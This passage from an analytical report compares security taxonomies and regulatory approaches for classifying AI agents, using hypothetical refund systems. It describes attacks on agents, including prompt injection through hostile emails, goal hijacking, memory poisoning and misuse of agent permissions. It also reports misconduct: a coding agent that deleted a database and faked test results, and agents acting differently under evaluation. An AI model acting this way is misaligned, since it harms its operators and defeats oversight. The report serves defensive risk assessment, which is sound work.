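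It leaves open whether consequences should determine how strong the controls are. Because the stakes are high, a bank should test its credit model thoroughly for accuracy and bias, give it a senior owner and let applicants appeal. It has no reason to test the model on sequences of tool calls, because the model doesn't produce any. System E needs those tests because its model chooses the steps, and it needs many of them because it pays out money. The harmless agent needs the same kind of test, but an afternoon of testing might be enough. On this view, the way a system works determines which controls make sense, and its consequences determine how much of each to apply. The OCC, a US bank supervisor, also ties the intensity of controls to potential consequences rather than technical sophistication.

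*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is one practical attempt at this. It scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including action authority, "blast radius" (how many people a failure could harm), reversibility, and temporal coupling (how far one action sets off others). A single 3 puts the whole system in the highest tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset one serious danger. System D would get a 3 for action authority because it can complete transactions.

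A credit model used only for advice would get a 1 on that dimension. It would probably still reach the top tier, but because it handles regulated data, not because its answer could lead to someone losing a house. ARC lists credit decisions as an additional factor, which affects the controls it recommends but not the tier.

The scores are also coarse. If the shop cut System D's limit from $200 to $20, the most it could lose in 1,000 wrong payments would fall from $200,000 to $20,000, but System D would still score 3 for action authority and stay in the highest tier. Dollar limits are among the cheapest controls available to the shop, but it has less reason to set them if they don't improve the score.

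## Security taxonomies compared: overlaps and gaps between lists for applications and for agents

System D is hard to file because two entries in one OWASP list could both describe it. OWASP also publishes two documents about agents, so the shop has three to choose from:

- The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks ten risks, numbered LLM01 to LLM10, for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August.
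- The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025, has entries ASI01 to ASI10. The letters stand for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.
- *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* is the threat guide that quotes the textbook definition of an agent. Version 1.1, also from December 2025, describes 17 threats, T1 to T17, and provides six questions for finding out which of them apply.

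### Components and actors

OWASP has only recently drawn a boundary between its two top-ten lists. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the application list covers risk when the model is a component inside an application. The agent list covers risk when the model becomes an actor that can call tools, retain memory between sessions and cause downstream effects.

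This boundary uses three of the four markers and omits control over the steps. It's also unclear whether an actor needs all three. If it does, System E stops being an actor when the shop wipes its notes after each case. If any one is enough, System C is an actor because it keeps notes, and System D is arguably one because its labels trigger payments.

OWASP's threat guide doesn't treat the boundary as sharp either. It acknowledges that "LLM applications can exhibit agency and agentic behavior" and that developers can write agents as LLM applications. Its table of common agent patterns includes automated returns processing, which fits System E. But the table also includes diagnosis tools that make recommendations and leave the final decision to a doctor, which is roughly how System A works with a clerk.

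OWASP's 2025 application list also covers agents, and did so before OWASP wrote a separate list for them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, summarises the application list. Its summary of excessive agency describes agents that choose their own extensions and call the model repeatedly.

### Six questions for finding threats

The questions in the threat guide come closest to a test that an organization could apply to its own systems. The last column of this table is inferred from OWASP's wording.

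| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | Refund desks where it is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent determine its own steps? | Goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), untraceable actions (T8) | E |
| Does it rely on stored memory for decisions? | Memory poisoning (T1), cascading hallucinations (T5) | C, and E if it keeps notes |
| Does it act through tools, system commands or outside integrations? | Tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), unexpected code execution (T11), abuse of agent protocols (T16), supply chain compromise (T17) | E, B if the model requests its own searches, and D if the payment code counts |
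| Does the system rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing (T9) | Probably all five |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelmed reviewers (T10), manipulated users (T15) | A, B and C, and E if a clerk approves payments |
| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | Poisoned messages between agents (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on groups of agents (T14) | None |

**Does it determine its own steps?** The main threat here is goal manipulation. An attacker might add small, logical-looking sub-goals to an agent's plan until the agent drifts from its task. A hostile email can make System D choose one wrong label, but it can change everything System E does for the rest of the case. OWASP also puts untraceable actions under this question, which is less convincing. System D doesn't choose its steps, but if nobody logs its labels, the shop can't find out why it paid a refund.

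**Does it rely on stored memory?** OWASP includes both short-term memory within a session and notes that persist after it. However, one of its scenarios exploits a lack of memory between sessions. An attacker spreads an attempt to gain administrator access over several sessions, so the system never processes enough of it at once to recognise it. If the shop wipes System E's notes after every case, the answer to this question becomes no, but a customer can then make a slightly different false claim each week without System E detecting the pattern. Ordinary code that counts claims per customer would catch this.

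**Does it act through tools?** Answering yes leads to six threats, more than for any other question. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. However, the question doesn't distinguish between kinds of tool. Unexpected code execution hardly applies to System E, which has no code interpreter, but it is a very serious threat for an agent that can run code.

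**Does it rely on authentication?** Nearly all business software does, so the question hardly narrows anything down. The threat behind it still matters because it involves a standard control for agents. Suppose the shop gives System E its own identity, as the six security agencies recommend. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to reach company services directly, bypassing the agent and its safeguards. The theft goes unnoticed until someone revokes or replaces the token, which is a reason to issue tokens that expire quickly.

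Some attacks rely on people to act on or approve what a system produces. OWASP describes a business assistant that reads a hostile document and gives the user the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. The user trusts the answer and makes the payment. The assistant only had to write text, so the same attack could work through System A if its drafts included payment details. Attackers could also flood reviewers with requests until they approve them carelessly.

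**Does it rely on several interacting agents?** None of the refund desks does, as described. In one scenario, an attacker gets a request passed back and forth between agents until one treats it as already validated by another and grants it.

The number of threats shouldn't determine how strictly the shop treats a system. In the table, System A has three threats, from the questions on authentication and people. System D has only one if the assessor looks at its model but not at the payment code. The two threats to human reviewers don't apply to System D because nobody reviews its payments, and that lack of review is the main reason to worry about it.

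The questions are better for finding threats than for testing whether something is an agent. OWASP doesn't present them as such a test, and answering no to the first question doesn't end the process. The shop can therefore ask all six about every system without first deciding which systems are agents.

### Where the entries overlap

OWASP intended the threat guide to cover only threats that are new or take a different form in agents, and refers readers to its other lists for the rest. Even so, the guide relates ten of its 17 threats to entries in the application list.

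Those references use the 2025 numbers, and every entry from LLM03 to LLM10 has since moved. For example, excessive agency has moved from LLM06 to LLM03, which used to be supply chain. LLM06 is now unbounded consumption, which is about runaway computing costs. Anyone using the lists together should match entries by name.

The following crosswalk uses the 2026 numbering. It combines the relations OWASP states with a comparison of the definitions, so some matches are matters of judgement.

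| Application list | Agent top ten | Threat guide | What the agent entries add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01) | Goal hijack (ASI01) | T6 | One planted instruction can redirect all later steps |
| Excessive agency (LLM03) | Tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | T2, T3, T9 | Harmful sequences of permitted calls, and credentials that spread between agents |
| Data and model poisoning (LLM05), hidden context exposure (LLM08), vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | T1 | False entries that the system saves while it runs |
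| Supply chain (LLM04) | Agentic supply chain (ASI04) | T17 | Components that the agent loads while it runs |
| Improper output handling (LLM10) | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | T11 | Agents that write code and also run it |
| Misinformation (LLM07) | Cascading failures (ASI08), exploitation of human trust (ASI09) | T5, T10, T15 | Errors that pass through several agents, and people who approve them |
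| Unbounded consumption (LLM06) | No entry of its own | T4 | Agents that start further tasks themselves |
| Only loose matches | Insecure communication between agents (ASI07), rogue agents (ASI10) | T7, T12, T13, T14, T16 | Mostly problems that need more than one agent |

Prompt injection and goal hijack have the same cause but differ in how far their effects reach, and so in how much a tester has to run. The shop can test System A by checking a single draft, but to test System E it has to plant an instruction in the first email and follow the case to the final payment.

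A real incident can also fit both an agent entry and an application entry. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give EchoLeak as their example of goal hijack. But EchoLeak also depended on software that loaded outside content while displaying Copilot's answer, and Invicti reports that the application entry for improper output handling now explicitly covers this.

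Excessive agency and tool misuse need different fixes, although they look like the same risk. Excessive agency is a design fault that exists before anyone attacks. Tool misuse can occur even when an agent has only the tools it needs, so an organization that has dealt with excessive agency may still be exposed to it.

The entries about stored information overlap less than their names suggest. Data and model poisoning corrupts what a model learns from, while vector and embedding weaknesses affect the index that software searches to find relevant text. SC Media notes that customers who share such an index may be able to infer things about one another's documents even when authentication controls are in place. Memory poisoning corrupts what the system saves while working.

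Hidden context exposure is the reverse of poisoning, because information leaves the model's input instead of entering it. Hidden context is whatever the model receives but the user isn't meant to see, such as the shop's instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved policies. The two problems can combine, because a customer who gets System B to reveal its instructions may learn which false claims are most likely to influence it. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover this text, so System E's instructions shouldn't contain the payment account's password or be the only safeguard against a $5,000 refund.

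### The supply chain contradiction

Version 1.1 of the threat guide contradicts itself about supply chains. In the overview, OWASP says that agent software makes supply chain risks worse, but that the guide adds no new threat for them because the application list already covers them. A few pages later, the guide lists supply chain compromise as threat T17.

The overview was probably left over from an earlier version. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe version 1.1 as a minor update that aligns the guide with the agent top ten, which does have a supply chain entry.

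Both positions have some merit. OWASP justifies T17 by arguing that agents run for a long time, keep state and call tools on their own, so one bad component can do more damage. That alone supports more of the usual control. Sotiropoulos's slides contain a better argument, which is that agents can load third-party tools, prompts and even other agents while they are running. A review before release can't check a component that the agent hasn't found yet, so the organisation also needs to check components as they are loaded. This extra check is necessary for an agent that looks for tools in a public directory, but not for System E, which has three fixed tools.

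T17 also shows how loosely incidents fit the categories. One of its two examples is a Replit coding agent that deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between test and live systems, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts, none of which involves a compromised supplier. The launch post for the agent top ten uses the same incident to illustrate rogue agents, a category that fits better.

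The other T17 example is Amazon's Q coding assistant, which Amazon unknowingly shipped with a destructive instruction that an attacker had added to its code. The launch post lists this incident under tool misuse. OWASP released both documents in the same month, and anyone who counts agent incidents by category will get different totals depending on which document they follow.

### How OWASP ranked the application list

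The 2026 application list is the first that OWASP based partly on incident records. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. According to Invicti, practitioners' votes carry three-quarters of the weight and incidents one-quarter.

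These weights don't fully explain the result. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two ranks, with a low score being worst:

Score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank by incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have come second on both, so its score of 2 would have put it first overall. Since prompt injection kept first place, OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, perhaps vote shares, or adjusted the order afterwards.

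Misinformation had the widest gap between practitioners' votes and recorded incidents. It ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh. Someone who trusts the record more than the votes could reasonably treat it as one of the most urgent risks on the list. In Invicti's hypothetical example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

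Unbounded consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth, more than excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third and which Invicti calls the biggest climb on the list. The ranking also can't support Invicti's interpretation of excessive agency's rise as a sign that agent deployments are where damage is happening.

Most of the weight in the ranking comes from votes, which measure what practitioners worry about. The incident counts measure how many problems were recorded in a database, but a flaw that researchers reported before anyone exploited it may count as much as one that attackers used to empty a bank account. The counts also don't show how many systems were in use. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while the number of agents doubles, the rate per agent has fallen by a quarter. Ranks are relative, so excessive agency would move up the list if the entries above it became less common.

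The excessive agency category can't be used to count agents, because it includes a drafting assistant with unnecessary permission to delete files, while an agent that gives a customer false information might be classified under misinformation. To measure the harm agents cause, someone would need to classify incidents by type of system, record the losses and compare them with the number of systems in use.

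The agent top ten contains even less information about frequency. OWASP developed it with more than 100 experts and a public consultation, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues write in the launch post that its entries "are not theoretical risks". They name an incident for six of the ten, but none for cascading failures or insecure communication between agents, which are among the entries most specific to agents. Agents have spread since December 2025, and examples may well exist by now, but the launch post isn't strong evidence that these two risks are common.

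### Taxonomies that start somewhere else

OWASP organises its lists mainly by type of threat. Other taxonomies classify the same risks differently, and in some of them it matters less whether a system is classed as an agent.

MAESTRO sorts threats by the system layer where they arise, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents. OWASP describes it as an extension of STRIDE, an established method for finding security threats. A reviewer could check System D layer by layer, first the model and then the software around it, without giving it a label. OWASP recommends considering MAESTRO but didn't build the threat guide on it, partly because formal methods can put off newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers ordinary application threats. That broader coverage is useful for a shop with all five refund desks.

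MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, organises them by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing data. This helps a security team trace an attack from start to finish. The 2026 application list includes a mapping to ATLAS and eight other frameworks. But ATLAS has no obvious place for System E's double refund, which was caused by an out-of-date record rather than an attacker.

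Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems distinguishes failures that are new with agents from known ones that become more serious in agents. This distinction matters most for deciding whether to treat agents separately. The taxonomy covers safety as well as security. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that it cites OWASP's threat guide, so it isn't fully independent of OWASP's work, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if two teams had reached it separately.

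AgentDoG describes each risk by its source, how the agent failed and the harm that resulted. This would have helped with the Replit incident, which OWASP had to put under a single heading each time. Describing risks this way also shows what different cases have in common. Suppose an outdated record leads System E to pay one refund twice, and a hostile email leads it to pay another twice. The sources differ, but the failure and the harm are the same, and a payment tool that blocks second refunds prevents both. However, someone has to establish the source, which may take a long investigation.

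Eticas found that agentic risks are thinly mapped. The mappings may have fallen behind the technology, or people may have filed agents' failures under older headings. OWASP's overlapping entries make the second explanation plausible for at least some of these failures.

SingGuard, a guardrail, covers 8 of 10 entries on one list, 6 of 10 on another, and 8 of 17 threats. These counts describe its scope, but they don't show how well it works on the entries it covers or that the remaining entries are more dangerous. A guardrail checks what passes through a model, so it could hardly be expected to find an access token in a badly configured storage folder.

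### What falls between the lists

The most serious gap in OWASP's agent documents is harm that involves no attacker. In Sotiropoulos's slides, most of the ten definitions describe attackers, poisoned inputs or compromised agents. The clearest exception is cascading failures, where the example is a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. But that definition requires several linked agents, so it doesn't cover System E, which is a single agent.

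The threat guide is inconsistent about misaligned behaviour. Its summary describes it as arising "without direct malicious input", but the longer description begins with attackers who exploit the system. Neither version fits the double refund very well, since System E pursued the right goal and deceived nobody. Although the double refund is one of the plainest examples of an agent failure, it fits best under excessive agency in the list for applications, because that entry covers damaging actions whatever made the model go wrong.

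Ordinary automation is another gap. Suppose the shop replaces the model in System D with a rule that pays whenever an email contains the words "arrived broken". The rule can still pay $200 to anyone who knows what to write, and it is probably easier to fool, but it falls outside all three documents because it has no language model. OWASP can fairly answer that it has other lists for ordinary software. But a company that uses the AI lists to decide which systems need careful review would stop reviewing System D carefully after this change, even though the risk remains.

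The lists also only partly cover interactions between systems. Suppose System E refunds a customer $60, and the customer's bank takes another $60 from the shop through its automatic process for disputed payments. Both systems followed their own rules. OWASP's entries on communication and cascading failures concern agents, but the bank's process may be a simple script. The shop would find the problem only by testing the two systems together or by comparing refunds with bank disputes afterwards.

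System E fits both top tens. System C is a component under the definition used here, but its biggest problem, memory poisoning, has its own entry only on the agent list. System D fits neither list unless the shop interprets an entry broadly.

In its defence, OWASP says it never meant anyone to choose a single list. When it announced the agent top ten, it said that the application list would remain a core resource and that it would align the two. In 2026, it also highlighted a separate crosswalk that connects its guidance with established security and compliance frameworks. According to Invicti, OWASP writes in the application list that neither top ten is complete on its own.

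This defence is good as long as the shop is looking for threats, because a gap between the lists does far more harm than a duplicate. If prompt injection appears on two lists, the shop loses a few minutes reading about it twice, and a reviewer who skips one list may still catch it on the other.

Duplicates cause trouble once the shop assigns work. If the application team owns LLM01 and a new agent team owns ASI01, each may expect the other to test System E against hostile emails. The shop can avoid this by keeping one register with an entry for each problem, such as "a customer's email triggers a payment to the wrong account". Each entry lists every OWASP code that applies and names one person who owns the problem.

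## Three ways to classify agents: a separate class, a graded scale or existing risk categories

OWASP can tell a shop to read all of its lists because they only describe threats, but a public body that wants extra checks on some systems has to say which ones. Public bodies have done this in three ways. Some treat agents as a separate class with its own guidance. Others grade systems on a scale and ask for more controls as the risk rises. US bank supervisors have kept agents inside the risk categories that banks already use. The shop would check System E carefully under any of these approaches, but they differ more on how to treat System D.

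### A separate class: the six cyber agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, is the clearest official example of treating agents as a separate class. One partner, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced it on May 1.

The agencies define an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. They name four traits that distinguish agentic systems from traditional systems built on language models. The refund desk entries below are inferences from those traits.

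| Trait | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplishes underspecified objectives | No. It picks from a fixed set of labels | Yes. "Close this case" leaves the steps open |
| Acts autonomously | Yes, if the payment code counts as part of the system | Yes |
| Follows goal-directed behaviour | No | Yes |
| Creates long-term plans | No | Doubtful. Most cases take a few steps |

System E is clearly the kind of system the agencies have in mind, even if its plans are short. The definition doesn't specify how many of the four traits a system needs, but one probably isn't enough, so System D is not an agent under this definition.

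System D isn't ordinary generative AI either. The agencies describe generative AI as making content for people to use or act on, which fits System A and its clerk, but only the payment code uses System D's label. The contrast between content for people and independent action leaves out models whose output goes straight into other software, so a shop relying on it could easily conclude that System D needs no special attention.

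The boundary also depends on small choices of wording. The original guidance defines agents as relying on "an AI model, such as an LLM", while its Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), defines them as relying on an LLM. A trading program that learned by trial and error, without a language model, could be an agent under the first wording but not the second. Both editions are mainly about language models, so the difference may be accidental, but a company that copied the definition into its own policy would have to choose which wording to use.

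#### What the label requires

Once a system counts as an agent, the agencies want organisations to use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that they also recommend deploying agents incrementally. The shop might start System E on refunds below $20 for one product and extend it from there.

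On a strict reading, the shop shouldn't run System E at all, because it reads home addresses and moves money. On a looser reading, a $60 refund to the card used for the order is a low-risk task, and the shop can limit the system's access. The looser reading seems more sensible, since a ban on every task involving personal data or money would rule out most customer service. But it lets the shop assess its own system, and the shop has an obvious reason to rate the risk as low.

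The agencies also advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. If half of the refund requests are for kettles that arrive cracked, better packaging may help more than any of the five systems.

#### Why a permission is more dangerous in an agent

One of the agencies' invented scenarios is a good argument for treating agents as a separate class. A company uses an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider isn't in the IT group that should be able to delete logs, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion.

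An ordinary patching script might have the same excessive permissions, but it accepts only the inputs its programmer planned for, so the insider would have to break into it or rewrite it to delete anything. An agent accepts requests in plain language, so anyone who can send it a message can try to use whatever it is allowed to do. This is a difference in kind, not only in degree, because an agent's excessive permissions may be enough to cause harm without anything else going wrong first.

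The agencies sort agents' risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Conventional security reviews are least likely to cover the behaviour risks. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. Similarly, if the shop measured System E by how quickly it closes cases, refunding everyone would be the quickest way to do well. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the shop would still need to monitor System E's real cases even if it tested well.

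Some structural risks come from how agents pick tools. According to the agencies, agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a supplier's marketing copy can affect security. This matters little for System E because its tools are fixed.

#### The case against a separate class

The agencies write that the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks is disappearing as organisations build AI into their work, and most of their remedies, such as granting the least privilege that a job requires, are decades old. A separate class for agents is still consistent with this, just as hospitals have separate guidance for treating children without having separate medicine for them. Security teams can use the class to decide when to consult the guidance, which they can then apply within their usual processes.

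More seriously, the label gives companies a reason to avoid it. Suppose the shop doesn't want to defend System E as low-risk. It could replace the loop with a fixed series of yes-or-no questions to the model, with each answer leading to a branch written by a programmer. The new version has no underspecified objective and makes no plans, so it probably no longer belongs to the class. It can still pay the same refunds to the same customers, but the shop no longer has to ask whether the task is low-risk.

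This change would help the shop's reviewers, who could then find every place where the code makes a payment. But the guidance would no longer restrict the system, even though the payments would be as risky as before. The agencies could fix this by applying the low-risk rule to any system that can act without a person's approval, and keeping the separate agent class for tests and monitoring that only make sense when a model chooses the steps.

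### Harnesses and control overlays

The Australian Signals Directorate has since shifted some of the attention from agents to their harnesses. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses* dates the harness update to July 13, 2026. The update is the third in a series on advanced AI and cyber security that began in April. The agency says harnesses coordinate how models receive tasks, how their outputs are checked, and how several models or specialised agents work together on long jobs such as finding vulnerabilities. It also says a good harness can make up for a weaker model, citing evidence that includes results from CyberGym, a security benchmark.

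The evidence concerns how well systems do security work, not how often agents make mistakes. A more elaborate harness may also make a system safer, since it can include checks on the model's output. The presence of a harness therefore doesn't help much in deciding what belongs in the class, but a change to the harness can be a reason to review a system again. Suppose a programmer changes System E's harness so that it automatically retries any payment that times out. If the bank completed the first payment but its confirmation was late, the customer gets $60 twice. The model, tools and permissions haven't changed, so a company that reviews only new models would miss the problem. The inventory entry for System E should therefore include the harness version.

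*ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, the Australian Signals Directorate's announcement of a separate publication, covers governance and operational risk as well as security.

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a way to give agents their own class without creating a new set of controls. It would use overlays, each of which adapts controls from NIST's existing security catalogue to one kind of system. One overlay would cover single agents, another would cover several agents working together, and others would cover generative AI, predictive AI and AI developers. NIST also began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, so its terms may still change.

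System E would use the single-agent overlay. System D is harder to place because its language model is generative but does a predictive job, sorting requests into categories. This uncertainty matters less with overlays than under the agencies' guidance. The overlays all draw on the same catalogue, so if the shop picks the wrong one, it still gets a set of security controls. That set might be a poor one, though, since advice on protecting a chat assistant would hardly help against a customer who lies about a kettle.

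### A graded scale: Singapore's framework and two called ARC

People who prefer a graded scale to separate classes argue that small differences between systems shouldn't lead to large differences in treatment. Raising System D's limit from $200 to $210 or giving System B one more search tool doesn't make either one a different kind of system. The academic scales of autonomy rest on a similar idea, but the frameworks below also take account of what a system can affect.

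Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, asks organisations to assess, before deploying an agent, how likely it is to fail and how bad a failure would be. The factors include the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can make changes or only read, whether its actions are reversible, and how autonomous it is. The organisation then limits the agent accordingly, for instance by removing tools. The framework also covers human accountability, technical controls and what users need to know.

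These questions work for the refund desks, although System D may fall outside a framework for agents. Both D and E can move money, which is hard to get back. E is also more autonomous, has access to more personal data, and can send emails as well as payments. The shop would presumably rate E as riskier, but the framework is more like a list of questions than a formula, so two assessors could disagree about how much riskier.

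Two more structured frameworks share the acronym ARC. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (Khoo and colleagues) comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and proposes classifying systems by what they can do. Under the TrustX Agent Risk Classification, a single top score puts a system in the highest tier.

GovTech's framework traces risk to a system's components, such as its model and tools; its design, including how the parts connect and who has access to what; and its capabilities. It links each source to particular things that could go wrong, and links those to technical controls. The TrustX framework instead combines its scores into a tier.

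| | GovTech's framework | TrustX framework |
|---|---|---|
| What an assessor gets | A list of risks with controls for each | A risk tier |
| System D | Controls on payments, and on code that acts on the model's label unchecked | Highest tier, because it completes transactions |
| System E | Controls on payments, emails and searches, and on a loop that the model directs | Highest tier, for the same reason |
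| If the shop removes System E's email tool | The controls for sending email drop out | No change |

The placements are again inferences, and for System D they require the assessor to count the payment code as part of the system.

The TrustX tier correctly indicates that a senior person should approve both systems, but it doesn't show that E, unlike D, needs tests of whole cases. GovTech's framework does better on that, because it bases the controls on a system's specific features. But it gives a manager with 40 systems no quick way to tell which to look at first. A company could reasonably use a tier to set the order of its reviews and a list of capabilities to decide what each review should contain.

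The main difficulty with any scale is that many controls don't come in degrees. The shop can't partly name an accountable owner for System D or partly give it an identity. Somebody therefore has to choose the score at which a system needs an owner, and two systems with nearly the same score may be treated differently. The scale still needs a dividing line, now between tiers rather than between components and agents, and people will argue about scores instead of definitions.

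A scale still has one advantage over a class, because it lets different controls start at different points. The shop could list all five desks in its inventory, since adding a line to a spreadsheet takes almost no effort. It could require an owner and a daily spending limit only for D and E, which pay without a clerk, and reserve whole-case tests for E. Under a single class, a system tends to get all of these controls or none. A scale loses this advantage if the framework ties every control to one overall tier.

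### Existing categories: how US bank supervisors handled AI

Banks already sort their risks into categories, such as credit risk (borrowers don't repay), operational risk (people, processes or systems fail) and compliance risk (the bank breaks the law). Bank supervisors took most of 2026 to decide whether agents needed their own category.

#### April 2026: a narrower definition of a model

From 2011, the main US guidance on banks' models was SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

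"Model" here means a complex quantitative method that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The 2011 definition didn't require the method to be complex. The new definition also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A footnote puts generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", while other AI models remain in scope.

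The guidance works much like a graded scale for the models it covers. A bank first considers a model's inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity and number of assumptions. It then determines how material the model is from the model's purpose and the bank's exposure, meaning how much its decisions depend on the output. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material, but it should examine a material model more rigorously.

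Several of the recommended checks would suit System E. The agencies want banks to validate a model before its first use where possible, compare its outputs with what happened, and have it questioned by independent experts with enough standing to get it changed. A bank could compare E's refunds with later findings about which claims were false. But this comparison works best for a model that produces one estimate at a time. It would show that E had paid too much, but not which of its eight steps went wrong.

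The same footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance to decide on controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, so leaving agents out didn't exempt them from control. In American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion writer objected that this left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The article also cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That percentage isn't very useful because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so almost any count of such lawsuits would have started close to zero.

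The criticism is fair. The supervisors said they left agents out because the technology is novel, but that is also why banks wanted advice. In the supervisors' defence, detailed guidance written in April could have been out of date by the autumn, and the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which announced the same guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

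#### September 2026: two other answers

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported on September 16 that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and AI-specific risk tiers for examiners without waiting for the federal agencies. Nine days later, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools for making sure these systems operate safely and should use them.

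#### November 2026: no separate category

The OCC settled on a view closer to Harker's. On November 4 it issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term taken from an executive order. The term covers everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, so it can apply to a modest fraud filter as well as to unusually capable systems.

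The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks don't need a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to accept) for it, because AI introduces, amplifies or modifies risks that banks already track. Suppose a bank used System E to refund disputed card charges. A double refund would be an operational loss, just as if a clerk had made it. If System E emailed one customer's address to another, the bank would have a compliance problem. The people who manage those risks know how to measure and limit them. A bank with a separate AI category might assign the losses to someone else or count the same loss twice.

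Within the existing categories, the OCC suggests that banks may classify uses of AI by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much of the deciding and acting the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. It contrasts these factors with technical sophistication, giving the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

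The example works because the two systems differ on all three counts. The rules-based agent moves money, the bank has delegated the decision to it, and perhaps nobody reviews the payment first. The drafting model has none of these properties, however advanced it is. At the refund desk, the drafting model corresponds to System A, and the rules-based agent to a version of System D that runs on a keyword rule. An assessor looking for the most advanced technology would examine A first, while one following the OCC's advice would start with D.

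Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a longer list of factors that a bank could consider, including reversibility, the scope of permissions, the sensitivity of the data, and how far systems depend on each other. Although the OCC rejected a separate category for agents, its framework includes an illustrative method for assigning risk tiers, as well as a lexicon of technical terms.

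The OCC's distinction between two kinds of oversight is useful for the refund desks. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, as the clerk does in System A. With a human on the loop, someone actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Practical ability is a demanding condition. If System E makes a payment every ten seconds, a manager who checks a dashboard twice a day has little practical ability to stop it, even with the authority to do so.

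#### A separate category and separate treatment

The OCC's rejection of a separate category is compatible in most respects with what the six cyber agencies want. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC describes how a bank might document what an agent is for, what it must not do, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The bank's inventory could link this information to an owner and to monitoring. The bank could also test how it would detect, contain and recover from the agent's failures. These measures cover most of what separate risk treatment means, but the OCC records any resulting loss under a heading the bank already had.

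The two sides differ more on what agents should be used for. The cyber agencies tell organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks. The OCC lists credit decisions and payments among banks' normal uses of AI, says it supports reasonable adoption, and suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences grow. A bank's security team could therefore ask whether System E should handle payments at all, while the bank's examiner could ask whether the system's controls are strong enough.

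The OCC also covers outside agents that deal with the bank, which an inventory of the bank's own systems would miss. For example, a customer might have an agent that files refund claims on their behalf. The bank didn't build it, can't test it and may not know it is there, but the agent could submit 50 slightly different claims in a minute. Fraud controls designed around how fast people type may not handle that.

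#### What can get lost between categories

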